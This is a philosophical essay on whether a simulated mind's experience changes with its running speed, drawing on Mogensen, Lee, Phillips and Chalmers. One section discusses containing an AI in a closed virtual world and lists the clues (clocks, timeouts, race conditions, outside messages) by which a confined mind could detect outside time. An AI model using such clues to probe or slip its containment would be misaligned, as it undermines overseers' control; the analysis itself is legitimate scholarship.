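Fast minds that are far apart also notice the time signals take to travel between them. Hanson estimates that emulations running at a thousand times human speed need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Light covers 15 kilometres and back in a ten-thousandth of a second, which would seem to them like a tenth of a second, less than a human reaction time. At a million times human speed, the same round trip would seem to take 100 seconds, and the emulations would have to be within 15 metres to avoid a noticeable delay.

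Emulations could run at enormously different speeds. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* describes some living whole lifetimes while others begin a single thought. At a million times human speed, an 80-year life takes 42 minutes. In that time, an emulation running at a millionth of human speed advances by 2.5 milliseconds. A slower emulation needs less computation but about as much memory to store its brain, so once memory is the main expense, slowing it further saves little.

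Running minds slowly could be useful on a long journey. A commenter on Centauri Dreams (2012), a website about interstellar travel, quotes a paper that proposes sending ten thousand simulated people to the stars in a 100-gram payload. The computer would run them slowly, so that they got the effect of relativistic time dilation without travelling at close to the speed of light. At a tenth of the speed of light, a journey of 4.2 light years takes 42 years, but passengers run at a five-hundredth of human speed would live through only a month. If they could read a physical clock on board, they could tell this from real time dilation, because the clock would record 42 years. Real time dilation would slow the clock as much as the passengers, so both would record a month.

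The outside world can also limit what a fast mind achieves. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes an argument for a "speed explosion", in which machines with human-level intelligence design faster processors and then run on them. If each doubling of speed takes two years of the machines' own time, the first takes two years by an outside clock, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on. The total is

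2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

so the speed would grow without limit within four years, although Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would stop this happening. The sum assumes that thinking is the only thing that takes time. If every new processor also had to spend three months in a factory that did not speed up, ten doublings would take about six and a half years, and the intervals would never fall below three months. Overcoming Bias likewise notes that factors other than thinking speed may limit how quickly a project can finish.

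### Closing the gaps

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) mentions speed mainly as a reason to upload, since people with biological brains probably couldn't keep up with faster machines. In the paper, an upload's artificial eyes and ears can connect to either a physical or a virtual environment. A virtual environment removes the falling mug, but the simulation is not necessarily closed.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers considers virtual worlds as a safer place to develop artificial intelligence and argues that the designers would have to stop information from leaking in as well as out. Only information that leaks in could help the inhabitants notice the speed at which they are run. People can watch a simulated woman on a screen without changing her state, provided that nothing they do in response affects the simulation. Chalmers also suggests that if the inhabitants of a virtual world had undesirable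 properties, their creators could slow down its clock speed instead of switching it off, because switching it off might amount to genocide if the inhabitants were conscious. The inhabitants would not notice the slowdown if their world were closed.

The most obvious clue to a simulated mind's speed inside the computer is the clock. If the mind can read it, the mind can note the time, do a fixed amount of mental arithmetic and note the time again. The designers can prevent this by replacing the real clock with a simulated one that advances by a fixed amount at each step of the simulation. They would have to do the same for anything else that reveals outside time, such as the dates on newly saved files. Even a temperature sensor could reveal the speed, because processors usually get hotter when they run faster.

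Timeouts, which limit how long a program waits for something before giving up, are harder to spot. Marcus Ranum, another commenter on Freethought Blogs, had helped to move an operating system to faster hardware in the early 1980s. He warned that if a system relies on a disk drive being ready after a certain number of clock ticks, and that number is suddenly a hundred times larger or smaller, the system can miss the drive's signal. Suppose an upload's program fetches old memories from a disk and gives up after ten thousand ticks. On a faster processor, the ticks run out before the disk responds, and the upload fails to recall a name it would have recalled at a lower speed. The solution is to pause the whole simulation until the disk responds. The pause changes nothing inside the simulation, so the upload remembers the name at the same step as before.

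Ranum also mentioned race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Suppose two processors share a stored value of 10, and one doubles it while the other adds 3. The result is 23 if the doubling comes first and 26 if the addition does. A change of speed that affects the processors unequally can change the order, and therefore the state of the simulation. The simulated mind might not learn anything from this, since it would not know which result to expect. But if one result were more common in slow runs, a mind that knew this could treat that result as evidence that it was running slowly. The designers can avoid the problem by making the processors take turns in a fixed order.

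A mind can also run at a different speed from its virtual surroundings. Chalmers describes a design, like that of many existing virtual worlds, in which one process simulates the physics of the world and others simulate the agents who live in it. The software has to keep these processes synchronized. If it sped up only the agents, they would see simulated mugs fall slowly.

An upload's speed is hardest to hide when it exchanges messages with people outside. An upload that runs a thousand times faster than a human and writes to a friend will wait more than three days of its own time for an answer that takes the friend five minutes. The designers could hide the delay by delivering every answer one simulated hour after the question. That hour takes 3.6 seconds outside, so the computer would have to pause until the friend had finished writing. At a thousandth of human speed, the hour would last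 six weeks outside, and the designers would hold the answer until it was due. They would also have to read the messages, because a friend who mentioned that it was now Thursday would reveal how much time had passed outside.

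## If the mind cannot tell the difference, is its experience the same?

Suppose the designers remove every clue that could let a simulated woman notice how fast her computer runs. One might conclude that her experience is the same at every speed, because an experience seems to consist of how things are for the person who has it, and nothing ever seems different to her.

This kind of inference can fail. As a toothache fades, there may be a moment when some pain remains but the patient cannot tell. The philosopher Timothy Williamson has argued that there is almost no mental state, not even pain, that people can always detect. Mogensen sets this argument aside and grants that people can always know such facts about their own experience. The argument would not explain much about speed anyway, because the toothache case depends on a difference too small to detect, whereas the woman would miss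 a difference in speed of any size. If speed changes her experience, she must miss the change for some other reason.

### Comparing every moment

Mogensen defines subjective indistinguishability by what the subjects could know at the time. Two experiences are distinguishable if, at any moment, either subject could know, going only by how things seem to her then, that her experience has some feature the other lacks at that same moment. They are subjectively indistinguishable only if neither subject could know this at any moment.

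To explain why we need to check every moment, he compares a person who is in pain for six minutes with one who is in pain for only one minute but has false memories of pain during the previous five. During the last minute, both are in pain and seem to remember five earlier minutes of it, so neither could tell which of the two experiences she was having. If only the end counted, the experiences would be indistinguishable, although the shorter pain is clearly not as bad. Including the first five minutes makes them distinguishable, because only one person is in pain then.

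The slowed simulation differs from the case of false memories because, in a closed simulation, the woman is in the same state at each step of both runs, so there is no earlier step at which she could have told them apart. But the definition is about moments of time, and a step that takes a millisecond in one run may take a second in the other. To apply it, we have to decide which moments of the two runs count as the same moment.

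### Which moments correspond?

Suppose that, by the clock on her wall, the woman reads for twenty minutes, has a headache for twenty minutes and then drinks tea for twenty minutes. At full speed, the headache lasts from minute 20 to minute 40 by a clock outside. At half speed, it lasts from minute 40 to minute 80.

One way to compare the runs is to start an identical clock when each run begins and match the moments when the clocks show the same time. At minute 30, the woman in the fast run has a headache and the woman in the slow run is still reading. Each woman can tell which of these she is experiencing, so the runs are distinguishable. The fast run ends at minute 60, so the second hour of the slow run matches nothing in the fast run.

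We could instead match moments by their place in the sequence. Minute 30 of the fast run then matches minute 60 of the slow run, since the woman in each is halfway through her headache. The two women are in the same state at every pair of matched moments, so neither could work out which run she is in from what she knows about her experience.

Mogensen thinks both choices beg the question. Someone who matches the runs by clock time seems to have assumed that objective duration is what matters, while matching them by how far along they are in subjective time seems to require assuming the opposite.

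The charge applies less clearly if we match the runs by counting steps, which an engineer could do without any opinion about subjective time. A musician can compare two recordings of a song note by note, even if one is at half the tempo, and find the same notes in the same order. But this comparison ignores how long each note lasts, so it does not show that the recordings are alike in every way. In the same way, matching by steps shows that each moment of the fast run has a counterpart in the slow run, but it leaves open whether the longer stretches of experience also feel the same.

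A defender of speed invariance might reply that the woman has no access to clock time, so a comparison from her point of view should not use it. However, she doesn't need that access for the first method to separate the runs. At minute 30 she only needs to know that she has a headache. She also has no access to the number of steps the computer has carried out, or to anything in the other run, so someone outside has to match the moments whichever method they use.

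We could perhaps match the moments at which the woman sees the same time on her wall clock, which uses only information she has. This is equivalent to the second method, because the clock reaches each reading at the same step in both runs.

The reply also relies on the premise that a difference the woman cannot detect is not a difference in her experience. The false memories show that this is wrong if it means a difference she cannot detect at one particular time. So the defender must instead hold that something a subject could never detect cannot be part of her experience. Many people find that plausible, but it is a claim about what experience is, and the proof that the woman cannot notice her speed does not support it.

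Mogensen also considers a proposal that doesn't require finding the right way to match the moments. It counts two experiences as indistinguishable if there is some one-to-one matching under which the subjects could never tell matched moments apart. The two runs are indistinguishable by this definition, but so are steady pains of one and two seconds in a mind with almost no memory. Mogensen therefore denies that indistinguishable pains must be equally bad.

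He repeats the example in an online summary of his argument, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* (Mogensen, 2024). A reader objected that the test was too easy to pass. Doubling pairs each number from 0 to 1 with exactly one number from 0 to 2, yet nobody would call the two ranges indistinguishable. Mogensen answered that his test also requires the members of each pair to be indistinguishable, and a number and its double usually are not. His answer is fair, but the example shows that the test leaves out the length of the whole experience, because it compares moments only one pair at a time. If a change of speed alters the woman's experience without her noticing, it probably alters a feature that a stretch of experience can have but a single moment cannot.

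### Quickly and Slowly

The most obvious thing that might differ is how long the stretch feels. In *Subjective Duration*, Lee examines this idea with two imaginary people, Quickly and Slowly. A one-second tone feels to Slowly the way a two-second tone feels to Quickly, and the same goes for every other duration and rate of change they can perceive. A bird crossing the garden seems leisurely to Slowly and twice as fast to Quickly. Neither is mistaken. Their names describe how fast the world seems to change, not how fast their brains work, and Slowly might well have the faster brain.

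Many people would explain the difference by supposing that experience has its own inner measure of duration, which Lee calls phenomenal duration. An experience's phenomenal duration would be part of what it was like to have it, and could differ from its length by the clock. An hour of Slowly's experience would then contain twice as many units of phenomenal duration as an hour of Quickly's.

If there is such a measure, the woman's two runs might differ in inner length. Whether they do depends on what determines inner length. If each step of processing contributes a fixed amount, the slow run has the same inner length as the fast one. If each second of clock time does, a run at half speed has twice the inner length. In that case, the woman would not notice the difference and would be wrong about how long things felt. The inner measure therefore makes it possible to deny speed invariance, but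 is not in itself a reason to deny it.

Lee thinks that there is no inner measure, partly because of experiments on the oddball effect, in which an unusual item in a series seems to last longer than the others. If one measure applied to all experience, stretching it should affect all the senses at once, so when an unusual sound seems to last longer, a light flickering at the same time should seem to flicker more slowly. Lee cites work by Pariyadath and Eagleman in which the flicker did not seem to slow. A defender of the inner measure could propose a separate one for each sense, or for each aspect of a sense, but would then have to say how many there are.

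A second reason is Lee's view of how people experience change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* describes several competing models, including some on which consciousness is momentary but can still present change and others on which it is itself extended in time. Lee holds that a person who hears one note after another has a single experience that presents both notes and their order, with no separate part for each note. Each of these experiences covers a short period, and a stream of consciousness is a long series of them. A half-second tone may seem longer in one of Slowly's experiences than in one of Quickly's. But Lee thinks that only these short experiences have a felt duration, and that no single measure of felt duration applies to the whole series. The argument depends on this view of temporal experience, which Lee defends mainly in other work.

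Lee also considers whether the inner measure could be the density of experience, meaning how much information passes through consciousness each second. He objects that hearing picks out much finer differences in time than vision does, but time doesn't seem to pass more slowly in hearing. When people close their eyes, the flow of information drops sharply, but time doesn't seem to speed up. A brain might use the flow of information to estimate how much time has passed, as a sailor might use the distance covered. But a creature with no mechanism for keeping time could have equally rich experiences without any sense of how long they lasted. Lee concludes that the flow of information could at most help cause a feeling of duration and could not be that feeling.

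### The same film at two speeds

Suppose that Quickly watches a two-hour film, and Slowly watches a copy sped up to last one hour. (Lee gives the fast copy to Quickly, but by his own definitions Slowly has to have it.) Slowly sees after twenty minutes what Quickly sees after forty, and it seems the same to both. A car chase that lasts ten minutes in Quickly's copy and five in Slowly's seems equally fast and exciting to each of them. Their experiences can match in this way throughout the film, even though time passes at different rates for them.

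Lee infers that the rate at which someone's experience flows is not part of what the experience is like. He points out that people who believe in the inner measure should agree, because on their view the rate is the number of inner units per unit of clock time, and nobody feels clock time.

A closed simulation is like this pair of screenings because the woman's surroundings always change speed with her. When the technicians halve the speed, her brain becomes more like Quickly's, and her world becomes like the slower copy of the film. If Lee is right, every moment of her experience is the same as before, and her experience has no separate felt length that could differ. Speed invariance would then hold for what her experience is like.

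Lee admits that his view has consequences that are hard to accept. It implies that five minutes of steady pain and fifteen minutes of equally steady pain are intrinsically alike for an ordinary person, since each moment of one matches a moment of the other. Lee used to think such consequences were reason enough to reject the view, but he now accepts them, arguing that introspection doesn't directly contradict it. Someone who is certain that the longer pain feels different can instead conclude that matching the moments doesn't capture everything about an experience, in which case the slowed simulation may also differ from the fast one.

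### What theories of felt duration predict

Theories of felt duration explain what makes an event feel long or short, so we can apply them to the slowed simulation. Suppose a singer in the simulated world holds a note for two seconds by the woman's clock. At half speed, the note lasts four seconds by a clock outside the simulation.

Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips explain felt duration by the relative speed of thought. An event feels long when an unusual amount of thinking, remembering or imagining goes on during it. The main evidence in *Perceiving the Passing of Time* (Phillips, 2013) comes from accident survivors. Noyes and Kletti interviewed survivors who had believed they were about to die. Of these, 78 percent reported a change in how time passed, almost always a slowing, and 68 percent said their thoughts had speeded up. One driver thought the car took about five minutes to stop,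 though it took a few seconds. Phillips suggests that people are directly aware of their thoughts speeding up, while Arstila suggests that they notice it indirectly, for example from how often they can shift their attention or begin a new action.

This theory predicts that the simulated note feels the same at both speeds. If the woman has three thoughts during the note at full speed, she has the same three at half speed, and she can shift her attention the same number of times. Mogensen objects that the theory has no natural unit for an amount of thought, which makes it hard to compare a person with a hummingbird. That problem doesn't arise for two runs of one program, because the thoughts are the same and any unit will give the same total for both.

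A different theory goes back to the nineteenth-century biologist Karl Ernst von Baer, who proposed that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that people measure time by how quickly the frames follow one another. In a modern version by the philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme, each frame feels like one unit of time, so an event feels longer if the experience of it contains more frames. Some evidence suggests that human vision works in frames. People looking directly at a spinning disc in steady light can see it turn backwards, as wheels sometimes do in films. In an experiment by Herzog and colleagues, two small shifts in opposite directions in a stream of lines cancelled each other out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. When there were three shifts, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, although the second and third were closer together.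 This would make sense if the brain had finished one frame and begun another before the third shift.

Some researchers link the frames to a rhythm in the brain of roughly ten cycles a second. If each cycle produces a frame, twenty frames make up the woman's experience of the two-second note. At half speed, the simulated brain produces only five frames in each outside second, but the note lasts four outside seconds, so there are still twenty. In general, suppose that the brain produces f frames a second at full speed and the event lasts D seconds. At r times full speed, the brain produces rf frames a second and the event lasts D/r seconds, so the number of frames is

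rf × D/r = fD

which does not depend on r.

The theory therefore predicts no change if a frame still feels like one unit when it lasts twice as long. For Merino-Rajme this is true by the definition of a unit, and Mogensen compares the frame to the metal bar that once defined the metre. But a critic could ask why a frame that stays in consciousness for two tenths of a second should feel no longer than one lasting a tenth. The evidence about human vision cannot answer this, because nobody has slowed down a whole brain. Merino-Rajme's *The Fragmentation of Felt Time* (2022) adds that attention can split off a branch of felt time, as when music on a train ride makes the journey seem shorter. This does not change the prediction, because the woman's attention moves at the same steps in both runs.

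An experiment with falling people fits Lee's own view that the felt length of an experience is how long it seems in retrospect. In *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007) had volunteers drop 31 metres into a net while watching a hand-held device that measured how quickly they could see. Their vision was no faster than usual, but afterwards they judged that their own fall had lasted 36 percent longer than other people's. The researchers attributed the apparent slowing of time to memory. Arstila and Phillips can accept the measurements, because they think that thought speeds up in an emergency but don't expect vision to. Either way, the woman's impression of the note when it ends comes from what the program has stored, so if she thinks at full speed that the note lasted about two seconds, she thinks so at half speed too.

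*Slow time perception can be learned* (Buckley 2014) lists four other possible explanations of why time seems to slow down in emergencies: the senses may record more data, the brain may sample more of it or process it faster, or memory may store it more densely. All four would give the same result for the simulated note, because each depends on how much is recorded, processed or stored during an event, and a time rescaling doesn't change those amounts.

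The agreement between these theories gives only weak support for speed invariance. They were developed to explain why time sometimes feels unusually slow or fast to people, and in all the human cases one process changes speed relative to another. A slowed closed simulation has no such mismatch. The theories predict no change because they measure felt duration by counts and comparisons, and a theory that included clock time itself would predict a change.

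### Must an experience last as long as it seems to?

One view does tie experience to clock time. Someone who has just heard a singer hold a long note would naturally say that the experience of the note lasted as long as the note seemed to. Phillips (2014), in *The Temporal Structure of Experience*, defends a general version of this idea, known as mirroring, which says that an experience must itself have any temporal feature it presents. For example, if you see a traffic light turn from amber to red, your experience of amber comes before your experience of red. Phillips accepts that, on this view, anyone who experiences an event as lasting two seconds must have an experience that lasts two seconds.

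Suppose experience does present durations in seconds. At full speed, the woman's experience of the note lasts two seconds and presents a two-second note. At half speed, her experience lasts four seconds, so by mirroring it must present a four-second note. The note would seem twice as long to her, and so would the gap between two ticks of her wall clock. Her experience would have changed, but she would still think and say that the note lasted two seconds.

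| What the feeling of duration depends on | Full speed | Half speed | Does the note feel longer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts during the note | 3 | 3 | No |
| Frames that make up the note | 20 | 20 | No |
| Impression when the note ends | about 2 seconds | about 2 seconds | No |
| Length of the experience compared with the gap between ticks | twice as long | twice as long | No |
| Length of the experience by a clock outside | 2 seconds | 4 seconds | Yes |

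The fourth row of figures shows Phillips's own position. He thinks people perceive only relative durations, such as one sound lasting twice as long as another, and need memory to judge a length in seconds. On this view, mirroring requires only that experiences stand in the same proportions as the events they present, and slowing everything down equally preserves those proportions. Phillips applies this to an imaginary planet called Speeded-Up Earth, where everything happens twice as fast as on Earth. He holds that its inhabitants would experience duration exactly as their counterparts on Earth do. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke invented the planet to argue for the opposite conclusion, while Chalmers has expressed sympathy with Phillips's view.

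Phillips has a good reason to avoid absolute durations. Suppose a climber falls for one second and the fall seems to her to last ten. If her experience presented ten seconds, mirroring would require it to last ten seconds, so she would still be experiencing the fall nine seconds after she hit the ground, when she might be unconscious. If instead she experiences the fall as lasting as long as a great deal of thought, her experience can end when the fall does, because a great deal of thought took place in that second. This case is therefore a problem for the only version of mirroring that predicts a change in the slowed simulation. Its defenders could reply that she only misremembers the fall, as Stetson and colleagues' results suggest.

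Other philosophers reject mirroring altogether. Daniel Dennett argues that the brain need not represent an event at the time it represents the event as happening. A novel can describe a trial before it describes the murder that led to it. Similarly, he thinks the brain might register a bang before a flash and still represent the flash as coming first. Phillips replies that a novel is a poor comparison because, unlike experience, it does not itself unfold in time. A film does, and the events within a scene generally take as long as the film takes to show them.

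Dennett also appeals to an illusion called the cutaneous rabbit. An experimenter gives someone five quick taps on the wrist, five more ten centimetres up the arm and another five ten centimetres beyond that. The person feels the taps hop up the arm at roughly equal intervals. The second tap feels slightly above the wrist, though it would have felt on the wrist without the later taps. Perhaps the person first felt it on the wrist and forgot almost immediately, in which case the brain presented the series again in a new form. That would break the match between experience and what it presents. Or perhaps conscious experience lags behind the taps, which is compatible with mirroring but needs a delay that may be too long.

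Phillips avoids both options by claiming that the basic units of experience are stretches of about half a second. If so, there is no fact about where the second tap seemed to be apart from how the whole stretch felt. Builes and Impagnatiello object in *Experience and Time* that basic experiences of this kind would make what someone experiences now depend implausibly on what happens later.

Someone who accepts mirroring for durations in seconds still has to consider how the technicians slow the computer. Uniform slowing would plausibly stretch the experience of the note, but a lower clock speed only adds waiting between ticks. A reader of Mogensen's summary suggested that this waiting might matter no more than a period of unconsciousness. If the woman is conscious only while the signals are moving, her experience of the note would be longer under the absolute version of mirroring only if the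 gaps count towards its length.

Someone who thinks that the program's state determines what the woman's experience presents can also resist the prediction more directly, by saying that it presents a two-second note in both runs. Her experience lasts four seconds in the slow run, so on this view an experience need not last as long as the event it presents, and the absolute version of mirroring is false. A believer in that version will reply that the program's state cannot determine everything about her experience. The woman's reports cannot settle this disagreement about what experience depends on.

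## What must experience depend on for the argument to work?

The proof about noticing covers only what the simulated woman can remember, believe and report. To establish speed invariance, a defender also needs a premise about what experience depends on. Philosophers usually state such premises in terms of supervenience. Experience supervenes on a set of facts if it cannot differ unless those facts differ. For example, the total on a restaurant bill supervenes on the prices of the dishes, because the total cannot change unless a price does. The prices can change without changing the total, however, if one rises by a pound and another falls by a pound.

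The supervenience premise in the argument about speed is this:

If two runs of a closed simulation differ only by a time rescaling, they do not differ in experience.

This is hardly more than speed invariance in other words, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts the conclusion. To support it, a defender has to name a set of facts, give a reason to think that experience supervenes on them, and check that a time rescaling leaves them all unchanged. (Another kind of support comes from gradual changes of speed, modelled on Chalmers's fading qualia, a thought experiment in which silicon chips replace a person's neurons one by one.)

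The more facts the set contains, the easier it is to believe that experience supervenes on them, because there are more differences that could explain a difference in experience. Many philosophers would accept that experience supervenes on all the physical facts. But those include how many seconds everything takes, which differs between a fast run and a slow run. So the defender's best choice is a set that contains as many facts as possible except the number of seconds.

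### Computation, organisation and physical events

The smallest set of facts in common use contains only those about the abstract computation. On a computational theory of consciousness, two systems that carry out the same computation have the same experience. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fourteen objections to consciousness in digital systems, explains that "the same computation" can mean either computing the same function or computing it by the same method. For example, a program that sorts a list by swapping neighbouring items computes the same function as one that merges shorter lists, but by a different method. This ambiguity doesn't matter for speed, because a slow run of the woman's program computes the same function as a fast one, by the same method.

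A defender could instead appeal to functional organisation, the pattern of causal relations among a system's parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the parts are made of. *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness* (Shiller, 2023) describes functionalism as the view that conscious experiences are "patterns of abstracted state changes". A functionalist need not believe that the brain computes anything. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* mentions a non-computational functionalism, on which consciousness depends on how the brain is organised but not on any computation.

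Functionalism does not settle whether speed is part of a system's organisation. Suppose the woman touches a hot pan and pulls her hand away. One functionalist might describe the pattern as "a burn causes withdrawal", and another as "a burn causes withdrawal within half a second". At a thousandth of full speed, her hand takes up to 500 seconds to move by the clock outside, which fits the first description but not the second. The same problem arises when the organisation is described with equations. If the full-speed system obeys dx/dt = f(x), the slowed one obeys dy/dt = r f(y), where r is its speed as a fraction of full speed, and someone could reasonably say that systems with different equations have different organisations. A defender of speed invariance therefore has to define functional organisation without rates and justify leaving them out.

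The largest of the three sets contains every physical event inside the system, how these events cause one another, and how long each lasts compared with the others. It leaves out only how many seconds each event lasts. For example, the set includes the fact that a burst of brain activity lasts three times as long as the pause after it, but not whether the two last 30 and 10 milliseconds or 30 and 10 seconds.

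The claim that experience supervenes on this set of physical events is weaker than the claim about computation. If the physical events determine which computation is performed, then anyone who thinks experience supervenes on the computation must also think it supervenes on the events. (The events may not determine it completely. Campero and colleagues describe a circuit that gives 5 volts only when both its inputs are 5 volts. It computes "and" if 5 volts stands for true, and "or" if 0 volts does.) The claim about physical events also doesn't require a computational theory of mind. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on brain chemistry, and that no program could be conscious, can still believe that a brain in which everything happened twice as fast would have the same experiences.

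The weaker claim also covers fewer changes of speed. Uniform slowing keeps every ratio between durations the same, but lowering the processor's clock speed does not, because it lengthens only the wait between ticks. A pause in the middle of a run changes the ratios even more.

| What experience depends on | Uniform slowing | Lower clock speed | Pause in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract computation | Same experience | Same experience | Same experience |
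| Functional organisation without rates | Same experience | Same experience | Same experience |
| Physical events and their ratios of duration | Same experience | Could differ | Could differ |

A defender could reply that only the ratios between the durations of whole steps matter. Those ratios stay the same at a lower clock speed as long as the ticks are regular. But this reply ignores what the circuits do within each step, and someone who started from physical events because they distrusted computational theories would want a reason for ignoring it.

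The set also has to leave out comparisons with anything outside the system. At half speed, for example, the woman's headache lasts twice as long relative to the technicians' lunch break. So even the weakest of these claims assumes that her experience depends only on what happens inside the simulation.

### Why the list of states is not enough

The proof showed that the state sequence is the same at every speed, so the argument would work if experience supervened on the state sequence alone. But a recording can have the same state sequence, and it would then have the same experience. The small machine described earlier had a counter, a log and a pain flag that was on at steps 3, 4 and 5. Someone could write its seven states on seven cards and turn them over in order. Campero and colleagues give a similar example from the philosopher Colin Klein, in which a videotape of a person's life goes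 through the same states as the person without carrying out a computation, let alone having a mind.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that we can match the states of almost any object with the states of a simple computing machine. Suppose a machine runs from step 0 to step 6, with a flag that marks pain switched on during steps 3 to 5, and a rock warms from 10 to 16 degrees. If we let 10 degrees stand for the machine's state at step 0, 11 degrees for its state at step 1, and so on, the rock passes through the whole sequence, with the pain flag on from 13 to 15 degrees. A longer sequence would need finer differences in the rock, but the method would be the same. If passing through a list of states were enough for experience, every warming rock would have pains and pleasures.

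Most defenders of computational theories reply that a system carries out a computation only if it would also have behaved correctly in other states. A device that shows 9 when someone enters 3 × 3 is not multiplying if it shows 9 whatever they enter. For the small machine, the rule f has to give the right next state from every state the machine could be in, including the ones it never enters. For example, if we set the machine's counter to 4 at the start, the flag comes on at once. The cards don follow the rule, because replacing the card for step 2 with a different one doesn't change the card for step 3. The rock doesn't follow it either, because the machine's log would keep a wrong entry if someone put one there, and nothing about the rock's temperature corresponds to this.

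A slow run passes the test. If technicians altered a value at step 4 of the woman's slow run, the next state would be whatever f gives for the altered state, just as in a fast run. A defender of speed invariance can therefore say that experience depends on the causal rules as well as the state sequence, without weakening the argument.

Some philosophers find it strange that experience should depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose the technicians disable a circuit that the woman's program doesn't use during her headache. Everything in the computer happens as before, but the computer would now behave differently in some states it never reaches. It is hard to see how this could affect her pain. Campero and colleagues report Klein's point that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking activity that would otherwise have happened, not by changing what idle neurons would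 have done. On integrated information theory, by contrast, consciousness depends on a system's whole causal structure, including its inactive parts.

The dispute is a problem for computational theories, but it matters little for the question of speed, since the fast and slow runs match both in what happens and in what would have happened. Someone who thinks experience depends on physical events has a simpler reply to the card example. Turning over a card is a different physical event from running a processor, so nothing follows about whether the cards feel anything.

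Campero and colleagues also compare a computer that runs an algorithm with a description of the algorithm on a wall. The wall shows every step in the right order, but the steps are laid out in space instead of time. They suggest that differences like this make the two distinct computational processes. Defenders of speed invariance then need to explain why experience should require time at all if the amount of time makes no difference. Their best answer is probably that experience requires causation. Each state of the computer causes the next, whereas repainting the third line on the wall would not change the fourth. Causing a later state takes some time, but defenders can say that any amount is enough.

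### The argument from Turing machines

A more direct argument for the premise starts from the standard definition of computation:

1. What a mind experiences depends only on the computation it carries out, in the sense in which a Turing machine carries out a computation.
2. A Turing machine's computation is a sequence of configurations, defined without any mention of clock time.
3. So a fast run and a slow run of the same program are the same computation.
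4. So the mind experiences the same in both.

Mogensen considers a version of this argument that also concludes that the two runs are equally good or bad for the mind. He rejects it because it "fetishizes a well-known limitation" of computational models. The definition of a Turing machine does not include time, which is usually an objection to the idea that the mind is a Turing machine.

He traces the objection to Tim van Gelder and Robert Port, who argued in 1995 that mental processes happen in real time, so a full account of them must describe "not merely what processes occur but how those processes unfold in time". Van Gelder favoured models built from differential equations. He and Port also thought it futile to add time to models that lack it.

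Defenders of computational theories disagree about that. Philosophers such as Andy Clark, Daniel Weiskopf and Gualtiero Piccinini think a computational model can be combined with assumptions about how long the brain takes for each operation. For example, a model of mental arithmetic might include two carrying steps for 58 + 67 and none for 52 + 34. The model alone implies only that the first sum takes more steps. If we assume that each carrying step takes half a second, it also implies that people will need about a second longer, which an experimenter can test. But this defense accepts that computational models leave out something real about the mind.

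A timeless model of the mind is like a map of an underground railway, which shows the order of the stations but often not the distances between them. A passenger can't conclude from the map that the distances make no difference to the journey, but doesn't need them to count the stops. The model might likewise leave out nothing that matters to experience. Mogensen's objection shows only that we cannot learn this from the model.

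The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises. The first premise is the doubtful one, because of the word "only". Psychologists can gather evidence that a computational model correctly predicts what people think, say and do. This evidence would support the claim that minds carry out computations, but not the claim that nothing else about the physical process affects experience.

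The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, also starts from the absence of time in algorithms, but sees it as one reason to doubt that consciousness is a matter of computation. He argues that brains work in continuous physical time, and that conscious experience seems to flow instead of jumping from one state to the next. A computationalist can answer that a sequence of separate states might still produce an experience of smooth change, as a film does, but this leaves open whether the speed of the sequence matters.

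### Two brains, one twice as fast

In an online discussion of Mogensen's paper, a commenter tried to save the conclusion without relying on a computational theory. The commenter imagined two identical brains that undergo the same physical events, except that one runs twice as fast, so its signals travel at double the speed and the intervals between firings are half as long. The commenter thought that any plausible theory of consciousness and moral value would give the two brains' experiences the same hedonic value. Computational theories imply this, but so do many others.

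Mogensen replied that his objection applied to more than Turing machines. It would be just as risky to infer that duration doesn't matter from a different model that lists the states of a brain and ignores how long they last, because that model would also leave out the fact that experience unfolds in time. But he stressed that he was criticising one reason for the conclusion and had not argued that the conclusion was false, so the two brains might still have experiences of equal value.

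The commenter accepted that the objection applied more generally, but asked why a timeless model had to be incomplete and what observation or intuition about consciousness it failed to explain. The mere fact that experience unfolds over time did not seem important to the commenter. Mogensen answered that this was the fact he had in mind, and that it clearly mattered for explaining consciousness as something that happens in the world. He agreed that people might doubt whether the way experience unfolds in clock time mattered ethically.

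By the end they disagreed about very little, and their example may not need a timeless model. We can say of both brains that a pain grew steadily, stayed at its worst for three times as long as it took to grow, and then stopped suddenly. This description includes time and lacks only a unit such as the second. A person who thinks that experience depends on physical events and the ratios of their durations can therefore agree with Mogensen that experience unfolds in time. But that person must still show that the missing unit makes no difference. The commenter relies on the judgement that the two brains are obviously alike, which not all philosophers who have considered similar cases, such as Speeded-Up Earth, share.

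The commenter also conceded that two such brains might be physically impossible, except through relativity, but thought that the right theory of consciousness should not depend on this. For particles to follow the same paths at twice the speed, they need four times the acceleration and therefore, by Newton's second law, four times the force. Nobody can make the electrical forces between the molecules in a brain four times as strong, so the two brains cannot have exactly the same physical events at different speeds. Their events could match in order and proportion, but not in force or energy, and the defender has to assume that the absolute size of these quantities makes no difference to experience either. An artificial brain made from different materials might come close to doubling the speed, as the commenter suggested, but the difference in materials might also affect experience.

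### Pauses and deadlines

One of the fourteen entries in Campero and colleagues' survey is titled "Physical Time matters". They class it as an objection to the usual definition of computational functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how a system computes, but not as a reason to think digital minds are impossible. A computer could still be conscious if its timing were right.

Their main examples come from a draft of Shiller's *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors of a GPU cluster?* (2025). Suppose someone pauses a computation in the middle of an experience and restarts it a thousand years later. Does the experience stretch across the thousand years, or does the subject feel nothing during that time? Shiller also asks about a computer so slow that it does nothing for centuries between steps.

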